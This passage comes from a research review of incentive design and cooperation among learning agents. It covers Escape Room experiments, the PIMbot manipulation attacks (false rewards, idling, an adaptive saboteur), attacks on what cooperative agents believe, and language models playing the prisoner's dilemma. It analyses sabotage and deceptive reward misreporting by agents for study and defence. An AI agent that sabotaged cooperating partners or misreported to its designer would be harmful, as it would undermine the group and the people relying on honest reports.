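IQ-Flow reached the optimal 28 in ER(5,2) and 45 in ER(10,5), counting environment reward only. Agents without incentives did poorly in both. MetaGrad reached 28 in ER(5,2) more slowly, but Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce its published result in ER(10,5). Their version did about as badly there as agents with no designer, even though they used the published learning rates for the agents, the designer and the charge. MetaGrad's success in the larger game may therefore depend on details of the implementation. The failed replication also makes it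 hard to say how much better IQ-Flow is, although Guresti and colleagues report that IQ-Flow was also faster than MetaGrad's published results.

### Several levers and a language model

The optimal incentives in the ordinary Escape Room do not need to change with the situation. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced MetaGrad's network with a few directly learned numbers that ignored the agents' positions and moves. This version performed just as well over ten runs. The game therefore tests whether a designer can find a good fixed incentive for pulling the lever, but not whether it can adapt that incentive to the situation.

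Gasztowtt and colleagues designed the Contextual Escape Room to require some adaptation. Only one of its several levers, chosen at random for each episode, opens the door. They used five agents and three levers, and two agents had to be at the active lever. The designer knows which lever is active and sets five incentives between 0 and 5, one for each lever, one for the door and one for the start. The best return is still 28, now counted per step. An incentive fixed on one lever would target the active lever in only a third of episodes.

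The researchers' own designer was a language model, either GPT-4o mini or Gemini-1.5 Flash, both small models from 2024. The model received a written description of the task, a history of earlier incentives and their results, and the location of a light that marked the active lever. It wrote out its reasoning and proposed five numbers as incentives. New agents then trained from scratch under those incentives (the paper gives both 500 and 2,000 episodes), and the researchers added the result to the history. The model's parameters never changed. It received the number of agents who went to each place and their total reward, but not their individual rewards or policies.

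In an example from its history, GPT-4o mini initially offered the largest incentive for the wrong lever, and the agents' return was −1 per step. In the next three episodes, it offered an incentive of 5 for the lever with the light, and the returns were 25.8, 28 and 25.8.

The next table gives averages over ten runs. The three bandit algorithms choose from a fixed list of options and gradually favour those that have worked best. AI Economist is an ordinary reinforcement-learning designer, originally developed to set taxes.

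| Designer | Return per step | Steps of play to converge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3 | 32 |
| Gemini-1.5 Flash | 24.4 | 34 |
| UCB (bandit) | 26.4 | 4,301 |
| Thompson sampling (bandit) | 25.1 | 8,126 |
| ε-greedy (bandit) | 24.0 | 4,840 |
| AI Economist | 23.5 | 5,050 |
| MetaGrad | 2.5 | did not converge |

The language models were much faster but not clearly better in the end. Their average returns had standard errors of about 1.7, large enough to account for most of the differences between the successful methods. Thirty-two steps is only six or seven episodes, but that excludes the hundreds of episodes that agents spent training under each proposal. UCB was also bound to start slowly because it had three possible values for each of five incentives. It therefore had to try 243 combinations for each lever, which took 3,645 of its 4,301 steps.

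The models' speed depended heavily on how the game was described. The models did significantly worse when Gasztowtt and colleagues removed all mention of levers and doors and asked them to maximise an unknown function. Much of their advantage therefore came from what they already knew about levers and doors, and it might be smaller in a game that is harder to describe.

AI Economist's success seems to conflict with the earlier result, since Yang and colleagues describe their failed baseline as formally equivalent to AI Economist. A difference in timing probably explains this. In the Contextual Escape Room, the agents finished training under a set of incentives before the designer received its score, so the score reflected the incentives it had just chosen. MetaGrad lacked this advantage because calculating the effect of its incentives through hundreds of updates would have taken too much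 computation, so its agents trained for only one episode between adjustments.

### What the incentives cost

MetaGrad also failed because it raised the incentives for both the active lever and the door to the maximum of 5. An agent then got 4 for pulling the lever and 4 for walking to a closed door, or 15 if the door opened, so it had no reason to pull. The incentive for the door kept rising because having more agents at the door meant a higher return whenever it opened. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that MetaGrad failed even in the original Escape Room when they removed the charge for incentives. Adding a charge fixed the problem when the active lever stayed the same, but when the active lever varied, every charge they tried drove all the incentives to zero before MetaGrad could learn to adapt. They acknowledge that they may have missed settings that would have worked.

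Each incentive has a maximum, but none of the three designers has a fixed total budget, and no agent gives up reward to fund the incentives. MetaGrad's charge for giving incentives at least encourages it to give as little as possible. In IQ-Flow the charge is optional, and the language models' goal doesn't include one. In the episode where GPT-4o mini achieved a perfect 28, the two agents at the lever received incentives of 5 each. Subtracting these, as Yang and colleagues do, would leave 18 instead of the possible 26.

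Agents in the Escape Room could easily supply the incentives from their own rewards. In ER(5,2), each of the three agents that leave could give up about 0.7 and keep more than 9. These transfers would only move reward between agents, so 28 would be the right figure for the collective return. If the incentives came from outside the group, 26 would be a better measure of the benefit. The distinction matters more when the reward gained through cooperation is only slightly larger than the reward given up for it.

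Yang and colleagues tested a self-funding scheme in a simulated economy, where the designer taxed agents' income and divided the proceeds equally. The designer was scored on a combination of productivity and equality. In one run that they examined closely, it first raised its score by taxing skilled agents until incomes were almost equal. Those agents then had little reason to work, and productivity collapsed, recovering only after the designer changed its taxes. A designer that looks only one update ahead can therefore choose incentives that do harm later.

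### Designers since 2025

Several newer designers assume less knowledge of the agents. The designer in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) infers agents' hidden traits from their behaviour and learns a model of how they will respond. Unlike MetaGrad, *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) doesn't differentiate through the agents' updates. Its planner observes the agents' actions, calculates how changes in them would affect the social objective, and adjusts incentives more slowly than the agents adapt. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the agents learn, but it assumes they would reach an equilibrium if the incentives stayed fixed.

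The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) learns about agents' private costs while steering their behaviour. The paper assumes that each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do, which isn't true in the Escape Room. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) allows agents to affect one another. Its planner sets incentives for a "season" of play, then uses a noisy record of what happened to choose the next season's incentives. The paper assumes that the agents play an equilibrium every season, so the planner doesn't have to deal with agents that are still learning.

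Language models have also taken on larger design tasks. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one model changes tax rates while others, acting as workers, decide how much to work. The prompts include the best results so far. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a designer chooses the instructions, feedback and tools for a second system that writes the agents' policies, so the designer influences the agents mainly through information.

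### Misreporting, holding out and hostile agents

Agents may be able to deceive a designer that relies on them for information. IQ-Flow needs each agent's environment reward, which a simulation supplies automatically. If the agents had to report it, an agent could claim that pulling the lever carried a penalty of 1.8 instead of 1. IQ-Flow would then have to offer more than 1.8, giving the agent a net gain of more than 0.8.

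Yang and colleagues choose not to address whether agents report their preferences truthfully. They argue that everyone may already know the payoffs in a social dilemma, that learning agents have no fixed preferences to report because incentives keep changing their rewards, and that their simulations study behaviour over time rather than equilibria. The argument about known payoffs holds for the Escape Room but is less convincing for some of the uses they suggest, such as managing electricity demand, where only a household knows how much it minds using less power.

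*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that starts with no knowledge of what the agents believe and pays them enough to make honest reports worthwhile. As it learns more, it lowers the payments while keeping honesty the best choice with high probability. Its cumulative excess cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks. The guarantee applies to rational agents, so it would not cover an agent that lies to cause harm even at its own expense.

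An agent could also hold out for a larger incentive without lying. In ER(2,1), an agent that accepts 1.05 for pulling the lever gains 0.05. If it refused until the designer offered the maximum of 2, it would gain 1. Ordinary learners don't plan this way because they treat the incentives as fixed, but an opponent-shaping agent such as M-FOS might learn to. The tactic would be harder in a larger group, where another agent could take the lower offer. It could not have appeared in the experiments with language models, because new agents replaced the old ones after every proposal, so none could benefit from an earlier refusal.

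In their three papers, Yang, Guresti, Gasztowtt and their colleagues tested only agents that pursue their own reward, not hostile ones. The closest test to interference was in Harvest, an apple-gathering game, where Gasztowtt and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to Gemini-1.5 Flash's history, such as a remark that apples belong to the rose family. These had no effect on its performance, but irrelevant facts are much easier to ignore than false reports designed to mislead. GPT-4o mini's Escape Room history does appear to contain an error. The door is listed as staying closed in the episode with a return of 28, which is impossible unless the door opened. The model still proposed good incentives for the next episode, but the same entry included the correct return.

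## A hostile agent in the Escape Room and the prisoner's dilemma

LIO and the central designers succeed because selfish agents respond to rewards. A hostile agent may respond differently, or not at all. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) put one manipulating agent among agents that use LIO, in which each agent learns what rewards to give the others for their moves. They ran each experiment 10 times, in the Escape Room games ER(2,1), ER(4,2) and ER(4,3) and in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. In a longer paper also titled *PIMbot*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an attack that adapts during training and tried it on a second kind of cooperative learner.

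The manipulating agent can interfere with the payments or choose moves that hold the group back. Nikkhoo and colleagues tested two versions of each strategy.

| Manipulation | What the agent does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring incentives | Learns only from its environment reward, but still pays the others | The group solves the Escape Room sooner, and the manipulator earns the most |
| False reward | Pays the others 50 per step whatever they do | The success rate falls to nearly zero |
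| Idling | Stays at the start | Success is zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3) but high in ER(4,2) |
| Minimising its own reward | Trains to lower its total reward | Much the same as idling |

### How many idle agents a group can carry

ER(N,M) takes M agents at the lever and at least one at the door, so the group needs M + 1 active agents. If one of the N agents idles, N − 1 remain, and they can finish the task only if N − 1 is at least M + 1:

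N ≥ M + 2

With k idle agents, the condition becomes N ≥ M + 1 + k. The next table applies it to the three games, with the collective return calculated from all the agents' environment rewards.

| | ER(2,1) | ER(4,2) | ER(4,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents needed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Active agents left when one idles | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Can the group still finish? | No | Yes | No |
| Best collective return, all active | 9 | 18 | 7 |
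| Best collective return, one idle | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The success rates that Nikkhoo and colleagues report fit this exactly. They call ER(4,2) redundant because it has an agent to spare, and the other two games non-redundant. The success rates of zero in the non-redundant games follow from the rules, so no learning method could have avoided them. The result in ER(4,2) is more informative, because the other three agents had to learn to manage without the fourth. Li and colleagues restate the condition less accurately. They subtract the number of agents the task requires from N, even though only the idle agent has dropped out.

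Under the rules of ER(4,2), the agents can't reach the optimal total reward when one of them idles, although Nikkhoo and colleagues write that they do. With all four active, two pull the lever for −1 each and two leave with 10 each, for a total of 18. If one idles, two still have to pull and only one can leave, so the total falls to 8. The success rate can stay high because an episode counts as a success when anyone gets out. An evaluation that records only this rate would therefore miss the loss of more than half of the group's reward.

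The others' share of that loss depends on what the idle agent would otherwise have done. If it would have left by the door, the other three still get −1, −1 and 10, and lose only the payments it would have made to them. If it would have pulled the lever, someone who would have left has to pull instead, and the three others' total falls from 19 to 8. A saboteur therefore does more harm by abandoning the lever than by abandoning the door. It also gives up less, because it avoids a penalty of 1 and forgoes only the incentives for pulling, rather than a reward of 10.

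According to Nikkhoo and colleagues, the other agents also tried to get the idle one to act by sending it negative incentives. The version of LIO that Yang and colleagues published doesn't allow negative incentives, so the plots may show payments as a cost to the giver, or the researchers may have changed the limit. The incentives had no effect on the idle agent, which had stopped following a learned policy.

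### An agent that ignores its payments

The group still succeeded when one agent, the manipulator, ignored incentives. With the manipulator present, training in ER(2,1) converged in 12,500 episodes, 37.5 per cent fewer than the 20,000 for LIO agents alone. In ER(4,2) it took 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000, a reduction of 25 per cent. The paper's table gives no spread across the 10 runs, however. The manipulator consistently earned more than the other agents. It is selfish but not hostile, since it trains only to raise its own reward.

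Li and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the manipulator's stable behaviour. Ordinary LIO agents keep adjusting to one another's changing payments, which can slow their learning, whereas an agent that ignores payments gives the others steady behaviour to adapt to. They report seeing the effect consistently in games with enough redundancy, but the larger speed-up came in ER(2,1), which has no redundancy.

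A simpler explanation is that the manipulator's presence determines each agent's role. Two identical LIO agents each have a reason to pay the other to pull the lever, and they need time to work out which of them will pull it. An agent that ignores payments has no reason to go to the lever, so its partner has to pull it from the start. Yang and colleagues' version of the game with fixed roles could help distinguish the two explanations. If both agents could pay each other in that version and the manipulator still sped up learning, the division of roles could not be the reason.

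In the prisoner's dilemma, the same behaviour lowers the group's total reward. Nikkhoo and colleagues report that the manipulator reached the maximum reward of 0 per round. Its partner then gets −3 before incentives, as when a LIO agent played an ordinary learner, so the pair's total is 1 lower than if both had cooperated.

### What a false reward does

LIO's incentive network can't produce an incentive of 50, because Yang and colleagues capped each incentive at 2 in the Escape Room. The attack assumes that recipients accept incentives of any size. Nikkhoo and colleagues chose 50 because it exceeds anything an agent can earn in the game. They argue that such a large constant outweighs all other rewards, so the recipients' policy gradient vanishes and their policies stop changing.

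This argument is wrong for a game of fixed length. Suppose that a constant k is added to the return after every action. Averaged over the actions that a policy π might take, its effect on the gradient is

k · Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) = k · ∇Σₐ π(a) = k · ∇1 = 0

On average, the constant doesn't change how training shifts the probabilities, however large it is. It rewards every action equally, and the probabilities can't all rise together because they have to add up to 1. The other rewards have the same effect as before. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who gets 50 a round whatever it does still gains 1 by defecting, so training will still push it towards defection.

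The payments make individual updates much noisier. Five payments of 50 raise the return from the first step by about 245 after discounting, while the largest reward in the game itself is 10. LIO agents in the Escape Room train on the raw return, so each update strongly reinforces whatever the agent happened to do, and these effects cancel out only over many episodes. Before then, a policy could settle on an early choice by chance. Subtracting a running average of past returns, a common practice in policy-gradient training, would remove most of this noise.

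Unlike a game of fixed length, an Escape Room episode ends as soon as someone leaves, so leaving forfeits later payments. The following calculation applies the rules that Yang and colleagues published and appears in neither PIMbot paper. It gives one recipient's total undiscounted reward, before any honest incentives from other agents.

| Recipient's choice | False reward of 50 per step | False reward of 2 per step |
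|---|---|---|
| Leave by the open door in the first step | 60 | 12 |
| Pull the lever in the first step while another agent leaves | 49 | 1 |
| Stay at the start for all five steps | 250 | 10 |

If an attacker pays s per step, an agent that could walk straight out earns 5s by staying and 10 + s by leaving, so it breaks even at s = 2.5. At 50 per step, it earns 190 more by staying, but at LIO's cap of 2, it earns 2 more by leaving. The cap therefore preserves the reason to leave with one attacker, but two attackers paying 2 each would exceed the threshold. A recipient would need to limit the total it accepts as well as the amount from each giver.

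The cap gives much less protection at the lever. An agent that pulls and lets another out also stops receiving false rewards. To make pulling at once better than staying for five steps, honest agents have to give the puller more than 1 + 4s, which is 9 when s is 2 and 201 when s is 50. In ER(4,2), only two honest agents can reward a given puller, and the cap limits their combined reward to 4. A small false reward can therefore block the task, even though any agent that reached an open door would choose to leave.

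Agents that could count steps could get around this by collecting the payments for four steps and opening the door in the fifth, when they had no future payments to lose. The false reward would then delay the exit but not prevent it. LIO agents see everyone's position but not the step number, although they might be able to infer it from their running record of incentives.

The results also count against the idea that policies stop changing. Nikkhoo and colleagues report some successes during the first 1,800 episodes, while the agents were exploring, and almost none by the end. If the policies had stayed as they were at the start, the successes should have continued. In ER(2,1), for example, two agents that choose among the three positions at random have a 2 in 9 chance of getting someone out at each step, or about 72 per cent over five steps. The agents may have learned to avoid ending the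 episode, or the noisy updates may have fixed them in an unhelpful habit. Running the attack in a game of fixed length would help to distinguish these explanations, because the agents could not affect when the episode ended and only the noise would remain.

### Why minimising one's own reward is a poor form of sabotage

Nikkhoo and colleagues made their fourth manipulator by reversing the direction of its training, so that it learned to lower its own total reward. They describe it as minimising the collective reward, which is a different goal. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that minimises its own reward will cooperate, which raises its partner's reward and lets a partner who defects exploit it.

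Incentive payments, the usual remedy for selfishness, make this agent less cooperative because it also tries to minimise the payments it receives. In the prisoner's dilemma, once its partner pays more than 1 extra for cooperation, cooperating gives the agent a higher total than defecting, so it switches to defection. In the Escape Room, payments for pulling the lever would likewise drive it away from the lever.

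Success fell to zero in the non-redundant games, while in ER(4,2) the other agents again finished without the manipulator. These results match those for idling, so the reversed training did no additional damage measurable by success rate. An agent that aimed directly at lowering the others' rewards would have been a better test of hostility.

### An attack that adapts

Li and colleagues gave the manipulator a goal of this kind in their adaptive attack, ADMO, which combines two objectives. The manipulator tries to widen the gap between its own reward and the others' average, with a penalty for the incentives it hands out. It also tries to raise the group's total reward if the researchers want it to profit quietly, or lower it if they want it to disrupt the task. These objectives can conflict, so at each update the method adjusts their weights to find a change in behaviour that serves both.

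Against LIO agents in the Escape Room, the adaptive manipulator earned noticeably more than the other agents, whose rewards fell or became more variable. Episodes became slightly longer in some configurations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the attack barely changed the results, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Yet an agent that merely ignored its incentives had reached the maximum reward in that game, so the simplest manipulation did better than the adaptive one.

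The reported rewards are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say that both players' rewards in the prisoner's dilemma were near zero, but the two players' payoffs never add up to more than −2 in a round. The plotted values may include incentives or use a different scale.

For a second target, Li and colleagues used the method that Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, call Reciprocators. Reciprocators can't pay one another. Each instead gets an internal bonus for returning help and harm in kind. The method first estimates an agent's influence on a partner: how much better or worse the partner can expect to do after the agent's actual move than after the moves it usually makes. A Reciprocator then keeps a running balance with each partner:

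new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner

In the next step, the Reciprocator's bonus is the balance multiplied by its influence on the partner. It therefore gains by helping the partner when the balance is positive and by harming the partner when the balance is negative.

For example, suppose that both players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 have been cooperating half the time. Counting only the current round, a player's cooperation leaves its partner 1 better off than expected, and its defection leaves its partner 1 worse off. If the Reciprocator cooperates while its partner defects, the balance goes from 0 to −2, and in the next round the Reciprocator gets a bonus of 2 for defecting and −2 for cooperating. If it defects while its partner cooperates, the balance goes to +2, and it gets 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting.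 That difference of 4 in favour of cooperating outweighs the 1 it would gain by defecting.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game. They report that Reciprocators led purely selfish learners into mutually beneficial behaviour and resisted exploitation by opponent-shaping agents. One reason they give is that a Reciprocator estimates a partner's usual behaviour from several earlier episodes. An opponent could easily shift an estimate based only on the latest episode. The method doesn't need access to other agents' learning rules, but it assumes that every agent can see the others' rewards.

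Li and colleagues extended the method to the Escape Room, the Stag Hunt, and prisoner's dilemmas with three and four players. In their Stag Hunt, each agent gets a reward of 5 if all N hunt the stag, and an agent that hunts a hare gets 1 whatever the others do. The table shows approximate success rates.

| Game | Reciprocators alone | With the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ER(4,3) | Over 80% | Near 0 |
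| ER(4,2) | Over 80% | Below 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 to 4 players | Nearly 90% | Below 10% |
| Stag Hunt, 2 to 4 players | 80–90% | Near 0 |

In Stag Hunt with LIO agents, success rose gradually over 5,000 episodes without the attacker and fell towards zero with it. Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that the attack works on modern learning methods and in harder games. But Stag Hunt and ER(4,3) require every agent to take part. An agent that always hunted hares would prevent every stag capture without learning anything, and an idle agent would prevent success in ER(4,3). Similarly, two players can't sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if one always defects. The near-zero results would be stronger evidence about the adaptive attack if the researchers had compared it with these fixed behaviours.

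For the Stag Hunt, Li and colleagues define success as an agent's reward divided by 5, so a group that gave up on stags and hunted hares would score 20 per cent. A score near zero could mean that the honest agents kept hunting a stag they could never catch, which would be a much worse failure than losing the stag. Or the measure may leave out most of the reward from hares, since they also say that it derives "primarily" from stag captures.

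ER(4,2) is the exception, because three honest agents can finish it whatever the fourth does. The attacker can't block the lever or the door, so it must have changed what the others learned to do. Retaliation may explain how, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose the attacker always goes to the door and never pulls the lever. The agents that pull keep helping it and get nothing back, so their balances with it become negative, and they start to earn bonuses for lowering its reward. Because the door opens for everyone, they can lower its reward only by leaving the lever, which also shuts out the honest agents. In a two-player game, tit-for-tat can punish a defector without hurting anyone else.

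If this explanation is right, redundancy protects a group from an agent that drops out, but not from one that provokes the others into dropping out. The two PIMbot papers don't compare these cases directly, because the idle agent faced LIO agents, while the attacker with a success rate below 30 per cent faced Reciprocators.

### Simulated robots and a small computer

Both PIMbot papers present the Escape Room as a task for robots. The researchers simulated it in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using models of TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. In the 2026 version, they varied the layout and starting positions and added some noise to the robots' sensing and actions, but kept the rewards and the rule for opening the door the same. The results matched the pattern in the abstract game. With one robot idle, ER(4,2) could still be solved, but ER(2,1) and ER(4,3) could not.

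Li and colleagues also ran the agents' networks on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, to measure how hard the attack made the device work. Another machine simulated the environment. The adaptive attack caused higher and more frequent bursts of processor activity, but no sustained overload. Li and colleagues also say the attack tended to raise the temperature slightly, but their plots don't consistently support this. In the prisoner's dilemma with LIO, the temperature scale runs from 51.0 to 52.2 °C with the attack and from 51.6 to 53.0 °C without it. The runs also differed in length, which makes small temperature differences hard to attribute to the attack.

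These measurements suggest that a robot would have the resources to run the attack alongside its other work. They do not indicate whether the attack would succeed among physical robots.

### Attacks on what agents believe

PIMbot's manipulator is a player in the game. An attacker might instead tamper with the information that cooperative agents learn from. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021), a preliminary draft, describes three targets for such attacks and tests one of them.

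The experiment used Trade Comm, a game in which two players each receive one of 12 items at random. Each player sends one of 12 signals to the other, and then both privately request a trade. Each gets a reward of 1 if both request the swap that matches the items they hold, and nothing otherwise. The players learned with a method that represents what an observer could infer about the hidden items as a list of probabilities. During training, the attacker altered these lists with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every number by a fixed amount in the direction that harms the players most. The attacker needed access to the players' policy parameters to calculate that direction.

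Without the attack, the players almost always reached the best possible policy within about 1,000 episodes. Players that trained under attack did not converge on it, and larger shifts generally did more harm. Fujimoto and Pedersen used only five runs for each condition, but even the smallest shift made a statistically significant difference. However, the shifts were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, in lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Changes that large would be easy to notice, and much of the concern about adversarial attacks is that they can be too small to detect. The players in Trade Comm also want exactly the same outcome, so the experiment doesn't involve a social dilemma.

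The second target is the average that agents rely on when a group is too large for them to track everyone. If an attacker shifts n of N observations by the same small amount ε, the average moves by nε/N. Each change can be small because errors in the same direction add up. Fujimoto and Pedersen propose this attack but don't test it.

They also propose an attack on social dilemmas themselves, in which the attacker makes each agent more likely to believe that the others are defecting. In an idealised version, the attacker gets a reward of 1 whenever its victim fails to cooperate, and learns which small changes to the victim's network cause this. They didn't test this attack either, but it might take little interference, since tit-for-tat is vulnerable to errors. An attacker who could choose the timing would need only two false reports of defection to turn steady cooperation between two tit-for-tat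 players into steady defection.

### Defences and what they leave open

Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that agents should keep exploring independently of any incentives they receive, or that a central unit should manage policies and payments. Li and colleagues suggest limiting incentives per step and per episode, authenticating messages and keeping a tamper-evident record of all payments. Neither paper tests these defences.

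A limit would reject a payment of 50, but the calculation above shows that a constant payment of 2 can still discourage an agent from pulling the lever. A recipient could cancel out a constant false reward by subtracting what each giver pays for staying put from what that giver pays for other moves. But an attacker could respond by paying extra for unhelpful moves, so a limit would still be necessary.

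Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, so it would stop an outsider from forging rewards or replaying old ones. The false rewards from PIMbot's manipulator would pass the check because it is a legitimate member of the group and sends them under its own name. A permanent record would at least show the other members who sent the rewards.

Exploration helps agents rediscover a good move they have stopped making, but it won't make them prefer that move if false rewards favor staying put. LIO agents in the Escape Room already make some moves at random throughout training, whatever incentives they receive. If the PIMbot experiments kept a similar setting, the false reward worked despite this random exploration.

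Letting agents refuse incentives seems a more direct remedy. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, gave LIO agents an action that discards the incentives they receive, though the sender still bears the cost. The thesis measures exploitation as how much better an agent would have done by learning alone, counting both environment reward and incentives.

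Chelărescu tested this in ER(2,1), with the reward at the door reduced from 10 to 1.1. With the usual reward, agents learning alone both walked to the closed door and got −1, so an unpaid agent at the lever was no worse off than they were. With the smaller reward, they learned to stay put and get 0. One of two ordinary LIO agents then clearly exploited the other, collecting the reward at the door while the other kept pulling the lever after it had stopped being paid. When the agents could refuse payments, both stayed at the start, which ended the exploitation but also the cooperation.

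The smaller reward made cooperation unusually difficult. Together, the two agents can gain only 0.1, so both benefit only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1. In the original Escape Room, both benefit from any payment between 1 and 10. The thesis is therefore good evidence that refusing payments can end cooperation when there is little to share, but weak evidence that it would do so in the original game.

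PIMbot's first manipulator also disregards its incentives, yet its group learned faster. The results may differ because only one agent in PIMbot did this, so its partner was still willing to work for payment. When both agents can disregard payments, neither can count on a payment having any effect.

Refusal also offers little protection from false rewards, because an agent that maximises its total reward has no reason to turn down 50 for doing nothing. Refusal doesn't protect the agents that give rewards either. Cleanup is a larger game in which one agent cleans a river so that apples will grow for another to collect. Chelărescu found that the collector gave away so much reward that it ended with about −60, while the cleaner got about 100. Two agents learning alone got about 5 each.

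None of these measures makes an idle agent move. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest redesigning such tasks to rely on fewer robots. Under the redundancy condition, this helps only if fewer robots are needed at the lever. Changing ER(4,3) to ER(4,2) lets the group succeed with one idle agent, and changing it to ER(4,1) lets the group succeed with two. Removing a robot from ER(4,2) without lowering the number needed at the lever gives ER(3,2), which a single idle agent can stop.

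## Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

The agents in the Escape Room experiments learned the game only by playing it. A large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about games, very likely including the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can describe the game and ask for a move. Further training on social dilemmas can make a model either exploit its partner or reciprocate, but most researchers test models as their developers released them.

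### How the game is put to a model

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), each prompt has three parts: the rules, the history so far and a request for the next move. The rules give the payoffs in sentences and state the number of rounds. Each game names the two moves with a random pair of letters, such as J and F, so a model can't simply favour the word "cooperate". After each round, a program finds the letter in the model's answer, works out both players' points and adds the result to the next prompt.

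Affonso gives sample answers to a prompt in which a model is about to play round 7 of 10. Both players get 3 points if both choose J and 1 if both choose F. If only one chooses F, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players chose J for four rounds, but in rounds 5 and 6 the opponent switched to F while the model stayed with J. Claude Opus 4.6 chooses J because mutual cooperation will benefit both players in the long run, and GPT-5 Nano chooses F because the opponent keeps defecting. Claude's answer is not typical of its play, since over all its games it cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent defected.

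The usual score is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the model cooperates. Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. Tit-for-tat would score 100 per cent on the first of these measures and 0 on the second, and a permanent defector would score 0 on both.

### Twenty-five models and thirteen fixed strategies

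Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers. Nine of the more capable ones played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing in each game. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another and themselves, with five trials per pairing. The 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma included constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation, win-stay/lose-shift and random play.

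| Model | Overall cooperation (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | In the last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

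These figures are only a rough guide to behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, because they pool ten games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. One of the four raises the temptation payoff to 7, so two players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other (3.5 per round on average) than by cooperating every round.

A model's overall cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. In the rounds used to calculate the conditional rates, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the opponents of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that also played other language models. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of those rounds instead of 37 per cent, closing almost half of the gap between the two models. However, the models' own moves caused part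 of the difference in how often their opponents cooperated, since strategies like tit-for-tat cooperate only with players who cooperate.

Affonso reports that the larger Claude models always cooperated with constant cooperators and much less with constant defectors, but gives no separate figures for constant defectors. The rates of cooperation after a defection allow a rough estimate of the damage. Claude Opus 4.6 opened every game by cooperating. If it then cooperated 4.5 per cent of the time, it would earn about 8.6 points over ten rounds against a constant defector, compared with 10 for defecting throughout. The defector would earn about 15.6, with most of its advantage coming from the opening round. Against Ministral 14B, which cooperated 24.1 per cent of the time after a defection, the defector would keep earning almost 2 points per round.

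Llama 3.3 70B was the only model to cooperate more often after its opponent defected (22.2 per cent) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3 per cent). This pattern gives a learning opponent a reason to defect.

Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation. The four larger Claude models support this, with overall cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, so knowing the developer does little to predict how often any one of them cooperates. The trends Affonso reports across generations are also uncertain. The reported fall in cooperation at OpenAI comes from comparing small models, ending with GPT-5 Nano, while the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. The reported rise at Google leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. By the paper's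 figures, defection rises from about 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, although Affonso warns that a company switching from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

The game had a known last round, when nobody could punish a defection. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1 per cent in round 9 to zero in round 10, while three of the larger Claude models still cooperated more than half of the time. Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, though they may simply not reason backward from the last round. Their behaviour makes them safer partners but leaves them more exposed to a selfish opponent, whose payoff for defecting in the last round is 5 against a cooperator but only 1 against Gemini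 3 Pro. Affonso nevertheless describes the behaviour as robust to exploitation at the end of the game.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, often cooperated in the unmodified single-round games, doing so about half the time in three of the four dilemmas.

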